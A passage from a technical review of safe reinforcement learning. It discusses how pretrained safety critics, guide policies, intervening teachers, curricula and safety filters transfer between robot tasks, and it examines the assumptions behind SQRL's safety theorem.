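so actions that the guide would rarely choose earn less. The weight β is the Lagrange multiplier that SAC-Lagrangian already applies to cost, so the guide's influence fades as the student becomes safe. Suppose the guide would choose one action with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.05. With β at 2, the second action loses 4.6 more reward than the first. With β at 0.1, the difference is only 0.23, and the student is almost free to ignore the guide.

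The guide can also take control. Under control-switch, the rule that worked best, the student starts every episode, and the guide takes over after the first unsafe interaction until the episode ends. Because the guide steps in only after an unsafe interaction, the rule makes sense only when the safety limit allows a few of them, and it would not help a robot whose first fall ends the episode.

The alternative rule, linear decay, starts with the guide in control and hands over to the student on a fixed schedule. Both rules give the student experience that it didn't generate, which can make its value estimates unstable. To compensate, Yang and colleagues weight each step by how likely the student was to take that action compared with the policy that took it, and limit these weights to between 0.1 and 2.

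### What the guide achieved

Yang and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The simplest environment had one hazard in a fixed place, and the hardest had eight hazards and a vase that moved to random positions before each episode. They ran every experiment with ten random seeds.

Control-switch kept the agent within its budget throughout training in all three environments. The only other method to do so used an expert policy already trained on the target task. The policy that had learned from that expert was unsafe once the expert stopped intervening, while the guide's student could act safely alone. Linear decay failed to keep the agent safe in the two harder environments.

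Yang and colleagues tested ordinary pretraining, the most relevant comparison for transfer, by training two constrained algorithms on the same bonus and then continuing to train them on the target task. Except for one algorithm in the simplest environment, this was no safer than learning from scratch, and it sometimes made the results worse. They suggest that networks trained on one reward adapt badly to another, and they saw this especially when the agent kept its old Q-function for reward. Keeping the safe policy separate and training a new student worked better than adapting the safe policy to the new task.

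They also removed parts of the method one at a time in the simplest environment:

- With the guide that lacked the movement bonus, the agent still collected its data safely but needed more interactions to find a good policy.
- When only the guide acted, data collection was safe but the student did not learn a safe, high-performing policy.
- When only the student acted, it eventually became safe but exceeded the budget early on.
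- Keeping the imitation weight fixed, or reducing it on a schedule, slowed learning without affecting safety.

The guide needs failures to learn from, and Yang and colleagues leave these out of their results. They argue that one guide can serve many tasks, so the failures need not be repeated for each task. Their safety argument also assumes that the source and target settings have the same safety dynamics, an assumption that Zubia and colleagues later relaxed with a more robust guide. Even with identical dynamics, a student may enter situations that a careful guide seldom visited in training, and the guide then has to recover from them. The guide is a policy rather than a critic, but it has the same coverage problem.

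In this method, the student starts with new networks for both cost and reward, so it doesn't inherit the safety critic the guide had during training. The experiments show that a safe policy can transfer when only the goal changes, but not whether the guide's critic would have made good predictions about the student.

### A teacher that steps in

An agent can also learn in the target environment if something rescues it before it fails. Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, compare this to teaching a child to ride a bicycle, first with training wheels and later with an adult ready to catch them. Their method, CISR, gives an automated teacher a fixed set of interventions. Each consists of a set of trigger states and a rule for moving the student agent from those states to safe ones. The teacher decides which intervention to use and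 when to switch to another, and it doesn't need to know how to do the task.

Two conditions make this safe in theory. To prevent failures during training, the trigger states must completely surround the unsafe states, so that the student can't reach an unsafe state without triggering a rescue. To make the student safe after the teacher is removed, the teacher must limit how often the student can rely on rescues. If the original task tolerates an average of 0.1 failures per episode, rescues and failures during training must together average no more than 0.1. A student that meets this limit is safe on its own, even if every rescue would have been a failure without the teacher.

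The teacher learns its schedule of interventions by trying it on one student after another. It moves to the next intervention when the student's return and the frequency of rescues both pass their thresholds. After each student finishes, the teacher adjusts the thresholds and the order of the interventions, using an optimisation method that needs few trials. In the experiments, four to seven numbers describe a complete schedule.

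Turchetta and colleagues tested CISR on two simulated tasks. In Frozen Lake, the student crosses a 10-by-10 map where it sometimes slips sideways. A soft reset returns it to where it was one step earlier, and a hard reset returns it to the start. In Lunar Lander, the student lands a spacecraft on a flat pad surrounded by rough ground that the student can't sense. The teacher intervenes if the spacecraft leaves a narrow or wide funnel-shaped region above the pad, or if it approaches the pad too fast or at too steep an angle. The table gives averages per student.

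| Task | Supervision | Failures during training | Success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | None | 3,075.6 | 76.8% |
| Frozen Lake | Hard resets only | 0 | 0% |
| Frozen Lake | Soft resets near danger | 0 | 85.0% |
| Frozen Lake | Learned schedule | 0 | 96.0% |
| Lunar Lander | None | 1,251.0 | 88.5% |
| Lunar Lander | Narrow funnel only | 0.9 | 72.7% |
| Lunar Lander | Wide funnel only | 3.5 | 79.2% |
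| Lunar Lander | Learned schedule | 1.7 | 89.2% |

Each intervention prevents nearly all failures, so the schedule mainly affects what the student learns. Hard resets alone sent students back to the start so often that they never found the goal. Soft resets let them find it, but also let them recover from mistakes in a way the real task wouldn't. The learned schedule starts with soft resets, then switches to hard ones. In Lunar Lander, it starts with the narrow funnel, which makes exploration easier, then switches to the wide one, which is closer to the original task.

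In one set of Lunar Lander results, training safely did not make students safer afterwards. Students trained with the learned schedule failed 10.5 percent of the time once the teacher was removed, compared with 7.9 percent for students that had trained without a teacher. The theoretical safety guarantee applies only to a student that meets the teacher's limits, and a student may not meet them after a finite amount of training.

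Students also fail while the teacher is being trained. For Lunar Lander, the teacher tried 14 schedules on ten students each. If those 140 students failed as often as the supervised ones in the table, they would have had about 130 to 490 failures in total, still fewer than a single student without a teacher has on average.

### What passes from one student to the next

A CISR student carries its policy and value function from one intervention to the next. Students learn from a single signal that combines the task reward with a penalty for violations, so the value function isn't a safety critic in the sense used here. A new student inherits the schedule of interventions but not the policy or value function.

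The schedule that Turchetta and colleagues optimised for ordinary Lunar Lander students also transferred to different students. Those with noisy position sensors had 2.6 failures during training, compared with 1,695.8 without a teacher, and succeeded 83.4 percent of the time, compared with 86.0 percent without one. Students with a smaller neural network had 1.9 failures instead of 1,175.0. But the interventions protected these students too, and for the noisy ones the teacher used exact positions that the students couldn't see. Most of the reduction in failures must come from the rescues, since even a single unchanging intervention achieved it. CISR therefore needs a working rescue system wherever the new student learns, whereas a pretrained critic is meant for places that don't have one.

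### Ordering tasks by danger

Rescuing a student means overriding the environment, which isn't always possible. A teacher can instead choose which tasks the student attempts. Most automatic methods for this choose tasks where the student already earns a high reward, and gradually move towards the target tasks. *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Koprulu, Simão and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can be unsafe when costs are separate from rewards. In the paper's maze, the target goals lie beyond a hazardous area. A leading curriculum method moves the practice goals straight towards the target goals and places many of them in the hazardous area, so the student can earn reward by driving into it.

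Their own method, SCG, describes each task by a few numbers, such as the position of the goal and how close the agent has to get to it. At the start of training, it favours tasks in which the agent has incurred little cost. Once the median cost among these tasks falls below a threshold, it prioritises tasks with high rewards. When the median reward is also high enough, it shifts the tasks towards the target distribution, keeping only those where the current policy is expected to be safe and successful. In the maze, the practice goals therefore follow a path around the hazard.

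Koprulu and colleagues measure safety by constraint violation regret, the total amount by which expected cost exceeds the budget over all training episodes. If the budget is 0 and three episodes have expected costs of 3, 1 and 0, the regret is 4. The regret includes violations on easy tasks as well as hard ones, so it is a stricter measure than one that leaves out the guide's training.

They tested SCG in the maze and in two robot simulations, one of which involved pushing a box, with a cost budget of zero in each. Judging by the median run, SCG was the only method that reached zero cost and the highest success rate in all three. It also had the lowest regret among the methods that achieved both in a given environment. In the maze, some other methods, including training on the target tasks with no curriculum, violated the constraint as little as SCG or less, but they didn't learn the task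 reliably.

In the box-pushing task, Koprulu and colleagues also removed the separate phases. Removing the opening phase, which favours low costs, raised regret only a little, but several runs ended with unsafe policies. Removing both that phase and the one for rewards produced the highest regret. The order of the tasks therefore somewhat affected the final policy as well as safety during training.

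SCG reduces violations but doesn't guarantee a limit on them. If the initial tasks are dangerous, it can take several rounds to find safe ones. The same agent keeps learning, so its policy carries over from task to task. Koprulu and colleagues don't test whether a safety critic trained on the early tasks could constrain a different agent on the later ones.

### Changing the constraint or the environment

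Other curricula keep the task the same and vary how much danger the agent may accept. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2025) gradually tightens the constraints during training until they match those of deployment. This can make a difficult task easier to learn, but the agent meets the full safety requirement only at the end, so the method suits a source setting where early violations do little harm. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) also uses a schedule of safety budgets, which it sets by rules of thumb and adjusts while the agent learns. Unlike CISR, it doesn't need to train a teacher on earlier students.

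Toonen and Simão (2025), in *Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning*, change the environment itself, but only slightly at each stage, so that what the agent learned in one stage remains useful in the next. They begin with a fixed curriculum, then extend it to adapt to each agent's performance. Like SCG, their curricula don't need a previous generation of students.

*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) generates a curriculum of training scenarios intended to improve a probabilistic guarantee about the agent's safety. It focuses on which scenarios to create and how to order them, and treats the transfer of knowledge between them as a separate part of curriculum learning.

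## Freezing the critic, updating it, or adding a recovery policy

When the target task begins, a pretrained critic can stay frozen or keep learning from what the agent does. SQRL probably freezes its critic. Recovery RL (Thananjeyan et al.) updates its critic and adds a recovery policy that takes control whenever the critic's risk estimate for an action is too high.

### What each choice costs

Freezing the critic preserves what it learned in the source setting, but also prevents it from correcting its mistakes. If it learned from 400 falls, a million steps without a fall won't change its predictions. Suppose the robot can take any action that the critic scores below 0.1. If the critic gives 0.05 to an action that makes the robot fall half of the time in the target task, the score will stay at 0.05 however often the robot falls, and the critic will never rule the action out. The policy may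 still eventually learn to avoid the action because falling cuts its reward short.

An updated critic could correct this error after a few falls. Sometimes it could do so without a fall, because it can raise an action's score after the action leads to a risky posture. As in SQRL's pretraining, updating is less effective at correcting scores that are too high for harmless actions, because the agent avoids those actions.

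Updating also becomes riskier as the agent improves, because a successful agent adds few failures to the training data. In one experiment by Thananjeyan and colleagues, 363 of the 20,000 recorded steps used for pretraining contain a violation, so a random batch of 1,000 steps includes about 18. If the agent adds 60,000 steps without a violation, a batch will include four or five. Training minimises the critic's average error, so the critic can get much worse at recognising those failures without the average changing much. And if the buffer has a fixed size and discards its oldest steps first, it will eventually contain no failures.

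### A second policy for getting out of trouble

In Recovery RL, the task policy is trained to maximize reward, and the recovery policy is trained only to lower the critic's score. At each step the task policy proposes an action. If the action's score is at or below the threshold, the agent takes it. Otherwise the agent takes the recovery policy's action, whatever its score.

When SQRL rejects an action, it draws others from the same policy, which doesn't work well if almost all the actions that policy proposes are dangerous. The recovery policy can choose actions that the task policy would never propose, but learning how to escape danger also takes data.

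Thananjeyan and colleagues built two versions of the recovery policy. The model-free version is a network trained to output the action with the lowest score. The model-based version learns to predict how the environment responds, then compares sequences of 5 to 15 actions and picks the sequence with the lowest total predicted risk. In both cases, the critic predicts failures under the combined policy, which includes any recovery. An action that leads to the edge of a drop can therefore get a low score if the recovery policy reliably backs away from the edge.

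Switching between policies creates a problem for the task policy's learning. Suppose the task policy proposes pushing a block to the right, the critic rejects this, and the recovery policy moves the arm to the left. If the task policy learns from a record that the arm moved left, it gets no example of what happens when it proposes pushing right, and may keep proposing it. Recovery RL therefore relabels the step, recording the push to the right with the state and reward that the move to the left produced. The task policy then learns as if the recovery policy were part of the environment.

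The critic and the recovery policy learn from a separate record that stores the action the robot actually took. This separation is necessary because a critic trained on the relabelled steps would learn that dangerous pushes are harmless.

### Deliberate violations as training data

Before the target task begins, Recovery RL trains the critic and the recovery policy on recorded steps that include violations. The recordings don't need to show the task being completed. Thananjeyan and colleagues steered the agent into obstacles in all the navigation environments and did the same with the physical robot. For the tasks that involved lifting a block out of a group, they guided the gripper towards the blocks and added random noise to its movements when it got close, so that it was more likely to topple a block.

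| Environment | Violation | Recorded steps | Steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | Hitting an obstacle or boundary | 8,000 | 455 (5.7%) |
| Navigation 2 | Hitting an obstacle or boundary | 8,000 | 778 (9.7%) |
| Maze | Hitting a wall | 10,000 | 1,163 (11.6%) |
| Maze seen through images | Hitting a wall | 20,000 | 3,466 (17.3%) |
| Block extraction | Tilting a block by 15° or more | 20,000 | 363 (1.8%) |
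| Block extraction with a moving arm | Tilting a block or touching the arm | 20,000 | 896 (4.5%) |
| Physical surgical robot | Touching an obstacle | 6,000 | 649 (10.8%) |

In the first six environments, which are simulated, Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five other safety methods, including their version of SQRL, and with an agent that ignored safety. All the methods that use a safety critic started with the same recorded data, so the comparison mainly tests how to use a pretrained critic. The original SQRL experiments didn't isolate this.

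In simulation, Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. Most of the difference came from fewer violations, since the other methods often completed the task about as many times. The tuning may have favoured Recovery RL, because Thananjeyan and colleagues chose the safety discount and risk threshold that suited it best, then used the same values for the other critics.

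The two recovery policies did about equally well at navigation, but the model-free one was much less effective at extracting blocks. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that planning with a model compensates better for errors in the critic. This is plausible because a network trained to find the lowest score will also find actions whose low scores are errors.

The physical experiment used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate and imprecise cable-driven arms. The robot had to move the tip of an instrument to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles, using only images from an overhead camera. Recovery RL was three times as efficient as the next best method. This result is weaker evidence than the simulations provide, because the experiment ran each method only three times and compared Recovery RL only with the unconstrained agent and one that used a Lagrange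 penalty.

### Which part failed

When a violation happens under the recovery policy, the critic must have detected the danger, though perhaps too late, whereas a violation under the task policy means the critic failed to detect it. In block extraction, at least 95 percent of violations happened during recovery. With the moving arm, 55 percent did for the model-free version and 27 percent for the model-based one, so the critic failed to detect a much larger share.

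On the surgical robot, every violation happened while the task policy was in control. A better recovery policy wouldn't have prevented any of these, because the critic hadn't activated it. Thananjeyan and colleagues see some promise in the opposite case, where the critic detects danger but the recovery policy can't escape it, because the robot could then ask a human for help.

### How much did updating help?

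Thananjeyan and colleagues also removed parts of Recovery RL in the block extraction task. Without pretraining, it did much worse. Performance fell much less when they kept the pretraining but froze both the critic and the recovery policy. When they removed the relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task.

They also found that 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good performance, and that performance was much worse with fewer. If violations were as common in the smaller set as in the full one, those 1,000 steps included only about 18 violations.

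These results favour pretraining and suggest that a frozen critic can be nearly as good as an updated one. But the recorded data came from the environment where the agent later learned the task, which is an easier case than transfer. The obstacles and dynamics were the same, so the frozen critic had few of the errors that a new environment would introduce. Thananjeyan and colleagues say the data could come from other tasks in the same environment, but for these experiments they recorded it using simple controllers.

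The experiment also doesn't show how badly an updated critic might forget. Recovery RL starts its buffer with the recorded violations and then adds new steps, so the critic can keep learning from the old failures.

### Protecting what the critic knows about failure

*FAITH* (2026), a method for training a safety filter for complex robots such as humanoids, also keeps earlier unsafe steps and near misses in the buffer while it updates the critic and the task policy changes. According to the paper, this preserves coverage of dangerous situations and reduces forgetting. The old data then has to be transferred along with the critic, because someone who receives only the trained network can freeze it but can't use the old failures to limit forgetting during updates.

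Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, instead froze their recovery policy during trial-and-error learning. They pretrained a robot arm on demonstrations, then let it improve by trial and error at pushing fragile objects, avoiding a moving obstacle and playing a simple form of football. The recovery policy learned from separate demonstrations of how to avoid or escape near-failures. They froze it because they had little failure data, and observed that this made exploration safer. They report 73.1 percent fewer failures that required human intervention and an 11.3 percent improvement in performance. These figures are for the whole method, so they don't show how much freezing contributed.

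Their critic is also frozen, but it is a world model, a network that predicts how the situation will develop and whether a violation will occur. To score an action, the model simulates a few steps ahead, using the task policy to choose the later actions. The prediction can therefore change when the policy changes, even though the model's parameters stay the same. A frozen Q-function can't do this, because the policy it learned from is built into its scores. Both kinds of critic still depend on the dynamics of their training data.

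### A filter for any policy

A critic can also be made less dependent on the policy by training it to estimate whether failure is still avoidable, rather than how often a particular policy will fail. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) train a Q-function this way in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*. Its equation uses the highest-scoring next action, whereas SQRL's uses an action from the policy. Stepping onto a ledge is therefore acceptable as long as the agent could still walk away, even if its current policy would probably step off the edge.

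In this method, a high score means safety. The agent earns up to 1 for each step outside the unsafe region, with more for staying further away, and receives a large penalty for entering it. If the penalty were fixed, discounting could give a positive value to an agent that is certain to fail. For example, with a discount of 0.99 and a penalty of 100, an agent that will fail in 100 steps could collect up to 63 before then, while the penalty would be discounted to 37. Its value could therefore be as high as 26.

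Sue and colleagues prevent this by increasing the penalty with the time step at which failure occurs:

penalty = 1 / (γ^t · (1 − γ))

With a discount of 0.99, the discounted penalty for a future failure is then at least 100, and the rewards collected before it total less than 100. In theory, the best achievable value is positive if the agent can still avoid failure and negative if it can't, so the natural threshold is 0. When the task policy proposes an action that scores at or below the threshold, the filter replaces it with the highest-scoring action.

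Sue and colleagues prove that this keeps the agent safe if the Q-function is exact and the agent starts in a state where it can still avoid failure. The proof also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. A learned Q-function is approximate, so they raise the threshold to leave a margin for error.

The filter was tested on a simulated car that had to reach a goal on the other side of a forbidden area. With a threshold of 67.38, the filtered car completed every test episode without a violation and earned an average return of 7.08. Two other methods were also always safe, and the better of them earned 2.84, but returns varied enough between runs that the filter's lead is uncertain. An unconstrained car earned 46.38 and was safe in 1.7 percent of episodes.

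Sue and colleagues also applied the filter to policies that hadn't trained alongside it, which is a more important test for reuse. Every episode was safe with two of the learned policies and with a policy that chose actions at random. With a third learned policy, 98.8 percent of episodes were safe. The forbidden area and the car's dynamics stayed the same, so these results show transfer between policies, not between environments. They report only safety for this test. They warn that the agent can get stuck if the task and the filter conflict strongly, because the filter repeatedly overrides actions that would make progress.

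They then trained a filter in a simulator for a soft robotic limb bent in different directions by heated wires. The limb had to stay within 30 degrees of vertical, and the simulator's typical error was about 15 degrees. On the real limb, the filter worked only after they raised the threshold to 90, which made it very conservative. A higher threshold can therefore compensate for some errors in a frozen critic. But the right value depends on how large the errors are, and finding it on a physical robot can cause failures.

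### Later work on filters

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) notes that a policy trained without knowledge of a filter may keep attempting unsafe actions. It proposes running the filter throughout training and treating it as part of the policy's environment, as in Recovery RL's relabelling. It proves that if the filter always keeps the agent safe, the policy can eventually perform as well as one trained under the safety constraints.

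*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same learned filter in training and deployment, so that robots learn strategies that seldom trigger it. The filter also interferes less than one that always substitutes the safest action, because it searches for the action closest to the proposed one among those the critic classifies as safe. It uses a fallback policy only if it finds no such action.

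Two other papers change what the filter learns. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the filter as a separate agent that receives a reward of 1 for each step in the safe region and a large penalty for leaving it. The filter's values give a lower bound on the expected time until failure, which is easier to interpret than a discounted probability. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives conditions under which a learned filter is provably safe. It tests the filter on benchmark tasks and leaves uncertainty about the system and use on real robots to future work.

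### Giving the policy a warning instead of a veto

A policy can also take the safety estimate as an extra input when it selects actions. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai et al., 2025) trains a network to predict how many steps remain before the agent reaches an unsafe state. The network outputs a probability for each range of steps, such as a 20 percent chance of danger very soon and a 60 percent chance of none within the period it covers. The policy receives these probabilities along with the state. The network scores states, not actions, so it isn't a Q-function, but it learns from the same kind of failure signal.

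The transfer experiment used two simulated navigation tasks. In the source task, the agent had to press buttons in the right order while avoiding moving objects and hazards. In the target task, it had to reach a goal while avoiding hazardous areas. The agent learned with constrained policy optimisation, which Srinivasan and colleagues had used as a baseline.

Mani and colleagues first transferred only the safety network and trained a new policy. With the network frozen, the agent learned faster and met the safety constraint sooner than an agent with no safety network. But a safety network trained from scratch on the target task led to better final performance. They attribute this to the dangers being in different places in the two tasks. When they updated the transferred network instead of freezing it, the agent still met the constraint sooner than with a network trained from scratch, and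 its final performance was similar.

They then transferred the policy as well. Adding the frozen safety network made learning much faster than transferring the policy alone, and updating the network improved both speed and safety. These experiments compare freezing and updating more directly than the Recovery RL ablation does, because here the task changed. The results favour updating but cover only one pair of tasks.

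It's also unclear whether the result would hold for a critic that blocks actions. A policy that receives the critic's risk estimate as an input can learn to ignore it when it's misleading, or to treat a consistently high estimate as harmless, but a mask with a fixed threshold rejects any action that scores above it. This difference may explain why the two approaches need different data. Srinivasan and colleagues avoided old experience because it made their critic too pessimistic, while Mani and colleagues found that experience from a range of past policies worked better than data from the current policy alone.

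Giving the policy an ordinary safety critic's estimate as an input didn't help in their tests. They suggest that constrained policy optimisation already had this information because it learns its own cost critic. The full distribution over steps did help, even without transfer. In a task where a simulated hand turned a pen, adding the distribution reduced the average number of drops during training from 6,667 to 4,797. That many drops would still be unacceptable on fragile equipment, so an extra input can't replace a filter where failures do serious damage.

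### When new learning erases old safety

Policies can also forget how to be safe. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) trained agents on a sequence of tasks using constrained policy optimisation. Violations rose sharply when the task changed from operating a faucet to pressing a button, and rose again when the agent returned to the button task, even though it had already learned to do that task safely.

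*On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2025) found that constrained policy optimisation forgot more than an ordinary algorithm combined with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to the network parameters that mattered most in earlier tasks. In the 2026 experiments, a version of EWC designed for safety avoided the increases in violations but succeeded at only 14 percent of tasks, compared with 85 percent for constrained policy optimisation.

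*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) replaces the penalty with a strict limit. The method starts with a policy that is safe in the source task and lists every state in which at least one action is dangerous. It then calculates how far each of the policy's parameters can move, in either direction, without making a dangerous action the most likely choice in any of those states. The policy learns the new task as usual, but after each update the method moves any parameter outside its allowed range back to the nearest limit.

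Suppose three of four possible moves are safe. If their probabilities add up to more than three quarters, at least one of them has a probability above one quarter and the dangerous move has a probability below one quarter, so the most likely move is safe. Anisimov and colleagues compute a single guaranteed lower limit on the safe moves' total probability across all the allowed parameter values, so they don't have to test each policy separately.

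The test of the method used a small frozen lake, where the agent learned to cross one map and then another with the holes in different places. The table shows averages over ten runs after the agent had learned the second map.

| Method | Dangerous states handled safely, old map | Safe episodes, old map | Success, old map | Success, new map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 88% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
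| EWC | 94% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

After ordinary learning, the agent still made the right choice in most of the dangerous states, but it fell into a hole in nine out of ten episodes on the old map. An agent that makes one wrong choice on its usual route will fail almost every time, however many other dangers it handles correctly. The effect was smaller in a second environment, where the agent collected safe apples and avoided poisoned ones. After ordinary learning or EWC, the agent also made unsafe choices in some dangerous states there, but it didn't encounter those states in its usual episodes.

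SafeAdapt's guarantee covers only the old task, so while the agent learns the new map, it can still fall into holes that weren't on the old map. The guarantee also requires a complete list of dangerous states and an agent that always takes its most likely action. On larger maps, preserving the old behaviour slightly reduced performance on the new task.

Anisimov and colleagues apply these limits to a policy, not a critic. Similar limits could in principle keep a critic's risk scores high for known dangerous actions while it learns about new ones, but the researchers don't test this.

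## When the task changes but the dynamics do not

A frozen critic is worth keeping only if its scores are still right in the target task. The most favourable case is a target task with the same dynamics and definition of failure, where only the reward or the starting states have changed. Even then, the kind of safety score that SQRL trains can badly underestimate the danger. The critic's equation contains neither the reward nor the starting states, but a new reward can change how often the agent takes a risk. Another kind of safety score stays correct in this case.

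### The lowest achievable risk

Suppose an agent takes an action and from then on does everything it can to avoid failure. The probability that it fails anyway is the lowest achievable risk of that action. With a safety discount, it satisfies

Q\*(s,a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[min Q\*(s′,·)]

SQRL's equation draws the next action from a policy, while this one uses the safest next action, so Q\* doesn't depend on a policy. It depends only on the discount, the failure indicator and the dynamics, so two tasks that share these have the same Q\* in every state, even if their rewards differ. Changing the starting states affects which Q\* values the agent needs, but not the values themselves.

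For deterministic environments, where an action in a given state always has the same result, control theorists have a related concept called the *viability kernel*, the set of states from which an agent can avoid failure forever. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safe Value Functions* that the ability to stay inside this set comes from the dynamics and is separate from rewards. In these environments, Q\* is 0 for any action that keeps the agent inside the kernel. If an action takes the agent out of the kernel, and the longest it can then delay failure is until k steps after the action, Q\* is γ^k.

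A mask that allows only actions with a Q\* of 0 therefore works for every policy. Each allowed action leads to a state with at least one more allowed action, so an agent that starts inside the kernel always has a safe action, however strongly the new reward favors unsafe ones. The filter of Sue and colleagues, which is also based on the assumption that the agent will take the safest next action, approximates this kind of mask. That may be why it worked with policies that hadn't trained alongside it.

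This argument fails if noise gives every action some small chance of ending in failure, because Q\* is then above 0 everywhere and the mask rejects every action. Someone has to choose a positive threshold instead, which doesn't protect every policy.

### A shortcut that passes the threshold every time

Suppose a delivery robot can take a long, safe corridor or a short ramp where it tips over 5 percent of the time. In the source task, it gets no extra reward for speed and rarely uses the ramp. With a safety discount of 1, its critic scores the ramp at about 0.05, almost all of which is the risk of the current crossing, because the robot will rarely cross again. This score is below a threshold of 0.1, so the ramp is allowed.

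The target task rewards speed, and the robot makes 20 deliveries per episode. It now takes the ramp every time, and the mask allows every crossing. The robot survives all 20 with probability 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, so it fails in about 64 percent of episodes.

| Ramp crossings still to come | Probability of failure | Within a threshold of 0.1? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | Yes |
| 2 | 9.75% | Yes |
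| 3 | 14.3% | No |
| 5 | 22.6% | No |
| 10 | 40.1% | No |
| 20 | 64.2% | No |

The ramp is as slippery as before, but the correct score rises from 0.05 for the source policy to 0.64 for the target policy's first crossing. A critic that predicted the masked target policy's failures and took the number of remaining deliveries as an input would allow the ramp only for the last two deliveries. The robot would then fail in just under 10 percent of episodes.

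Using Q\* instead wouldn't help. A robot that crosses once could use the corridor from then on, so the lowest achievable risk of a crossing is also 0.05. That number transfers exactly, but it is the total risk only if the robot takes no further risks, and the new reward gives the robot a reason to cross 19 more times. To keep the total risk of 20 crossings below 10 percent, each crossing could carry a risk of at most about 0.5 percent. Choosing a threshold that strict requires knowing in advance how often the target policy will use the ramp.

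Retraining the critic on the target policy is a better remedy in principle, but it fails if the discount is too low. If the 20 crossings are 25 steps apart in a 500-step episode, SQRL's default discount of 0.7 gives a failure at the next crossing only about 0.0001 times the weight of an immediate one. The score of a crossing is then about 0.035, regardless of how many remain.

### SQRL's safety theorem

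Srinivasan and colleagues prove a theorem that seems to rule out this outcome. It states that every policy the agent goes through while learning the target task keeps its discounted probability of failure below the threshold ε. The proof makes four assumptions:

- The critic is exact for every state and action in its experience.
- The probability that an action leads straight to a given unsafe state is either 0 or greater than ε.
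- The pretraining data cover all the states and actions that the agent meets in the target task. The appendix adds that the pretrained policy must give every action some probability.
- In every safe state, some action has a chance of leading to another safe state.

The proof is by contradiction. If the masked policy were too dangerous, it would at some point take an action that leads to an unsafe state with probability above ε. An exact critic would score that action above ε, so the mask would already have removed it.

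The second assumption excludes the ramp, since 5 percent is neither 0 nor above 10 percent. It also explains why the theorem could hold for a policy the critic was not trained on. An exact score can't be lower than γ times the chance of failing at the next step, whatever policy follows. With γ at 1, every action that could cause an immediate failure therefore scores above ε under any source policy, and the mask removes it under any target policy. As long as some action always passes the mask, this eliminates the risk of failure instead of only limiting it.

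Few noisy environments satisfy this assumption. In SQRL's own noisy navigation task, the chance of falling into the lava should rise gradually as the agent gets closer, so at some distances it will lie between 0 and 10 percent. The agent can accumulate small risks like these by taking them repeatedly.

The last assumption also seems too weak to support the proof. An action that fails 99 percent of the time satisfies it, because it has a 1 percent chance of leading to a safe state. The proof requires an action that scores below the threshold, and the appendix later states that the method works as long as the policy can propose such an action.

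#### Risks that the discount lets through

The theorem can fail when the discount γ is below 1, even if all four assumptions hold. The proof treats a failure probability above ε as guaranteeing a score above ε. But at SQRL's defaults of γ = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, an action with a 12 percent chance of immediate failure satisfies the second assumption and can score 0.084, which is below ε.

Suppose the source policy takes this action at most once, while the target policy takes it at every step. The mask approves it each time. The target policy's discounted probability of failure is then

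0.7 · 0.12 / (1 − 0.7 · 0.88) ≈ 0.22,

more than twice the limit in the theorem. Without discounting, 20 such steps end in failure about 92 percent of the time. Requiring every non-zero risk to exceed ε/γ, which is about 14 percent here, would close this gap, though it would also exclude even more environments.

#### Whose critic, and in which environment

The critic's definition uses the source dynamics, but the theorem's conclusion is about the target task. None of the four assumptions requires the dynamics to match. Coverage doesn't ensure it either, since the same action in the same state can have a different result in the target task. When only the reward changes, the dynamics are the same, so this problem doesn't arise.

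The policies still differ. The corollary that extends the theorem to every policy in the target task requires re-evaluating the critic for each policy, so it doesn't cover SQRL if SQRL freezes its critic. The appendix also claims that masking makes any policy at least as safe as the one the critic was trained with, even if the two were trained separately. The ramp is a counterexample to this claim when the second assumption doesn't hold.

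A critic that is correct for its own mask may not exist. Suppose the deliveries never end and the robot takes the ramp whenever the mask allows it. If the mask allows the ramp, the robot is certain to fail eventually, so the correct score is 1 and the mask should forbid it. If the mask forbids the ramp, a single crossing followed by the corridor scores 0.05, so the mask should allow it. Repeatedly recalculating the critic would make it alternate between these two scores. The 20-delivery version avoided this because the critic could use the number of deliveries left to score early and late crossings differently.

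### How a new goal breaks coverage

A change of reward most directly threatens the coverage assumption. If the source task kept a robot near the middle of a room and the target task rewards it for reaching a corner, the robot will soon reach positions for which its critic has no data. The critic's neural network still outputs a score for those positions, and the score may be far too low. New starting states can put the robot in such positions from the first step.

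Requiring the pretrained policy to give every action some probability doesn't help much in practice. An algorithm like SAC typically uses a bell-shaped distribution, which meets this requirement. But an action that the policy takes once in a million steps may well be missing from the 500,000 steps of pretraining that SQRL used for the Minitaur.

Limited data can even be an advantage while the policy stays the same. In *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) study a safety constraint that replaces a policy's action, when necessary, with the closest action it allows. They prove that the constraint can be wrong about many actions and still make that policy safe. It has to allow the closest safe action and exclude the *critical set*, which is their term for the unsafe actions that are at least as close to the policy's choice.

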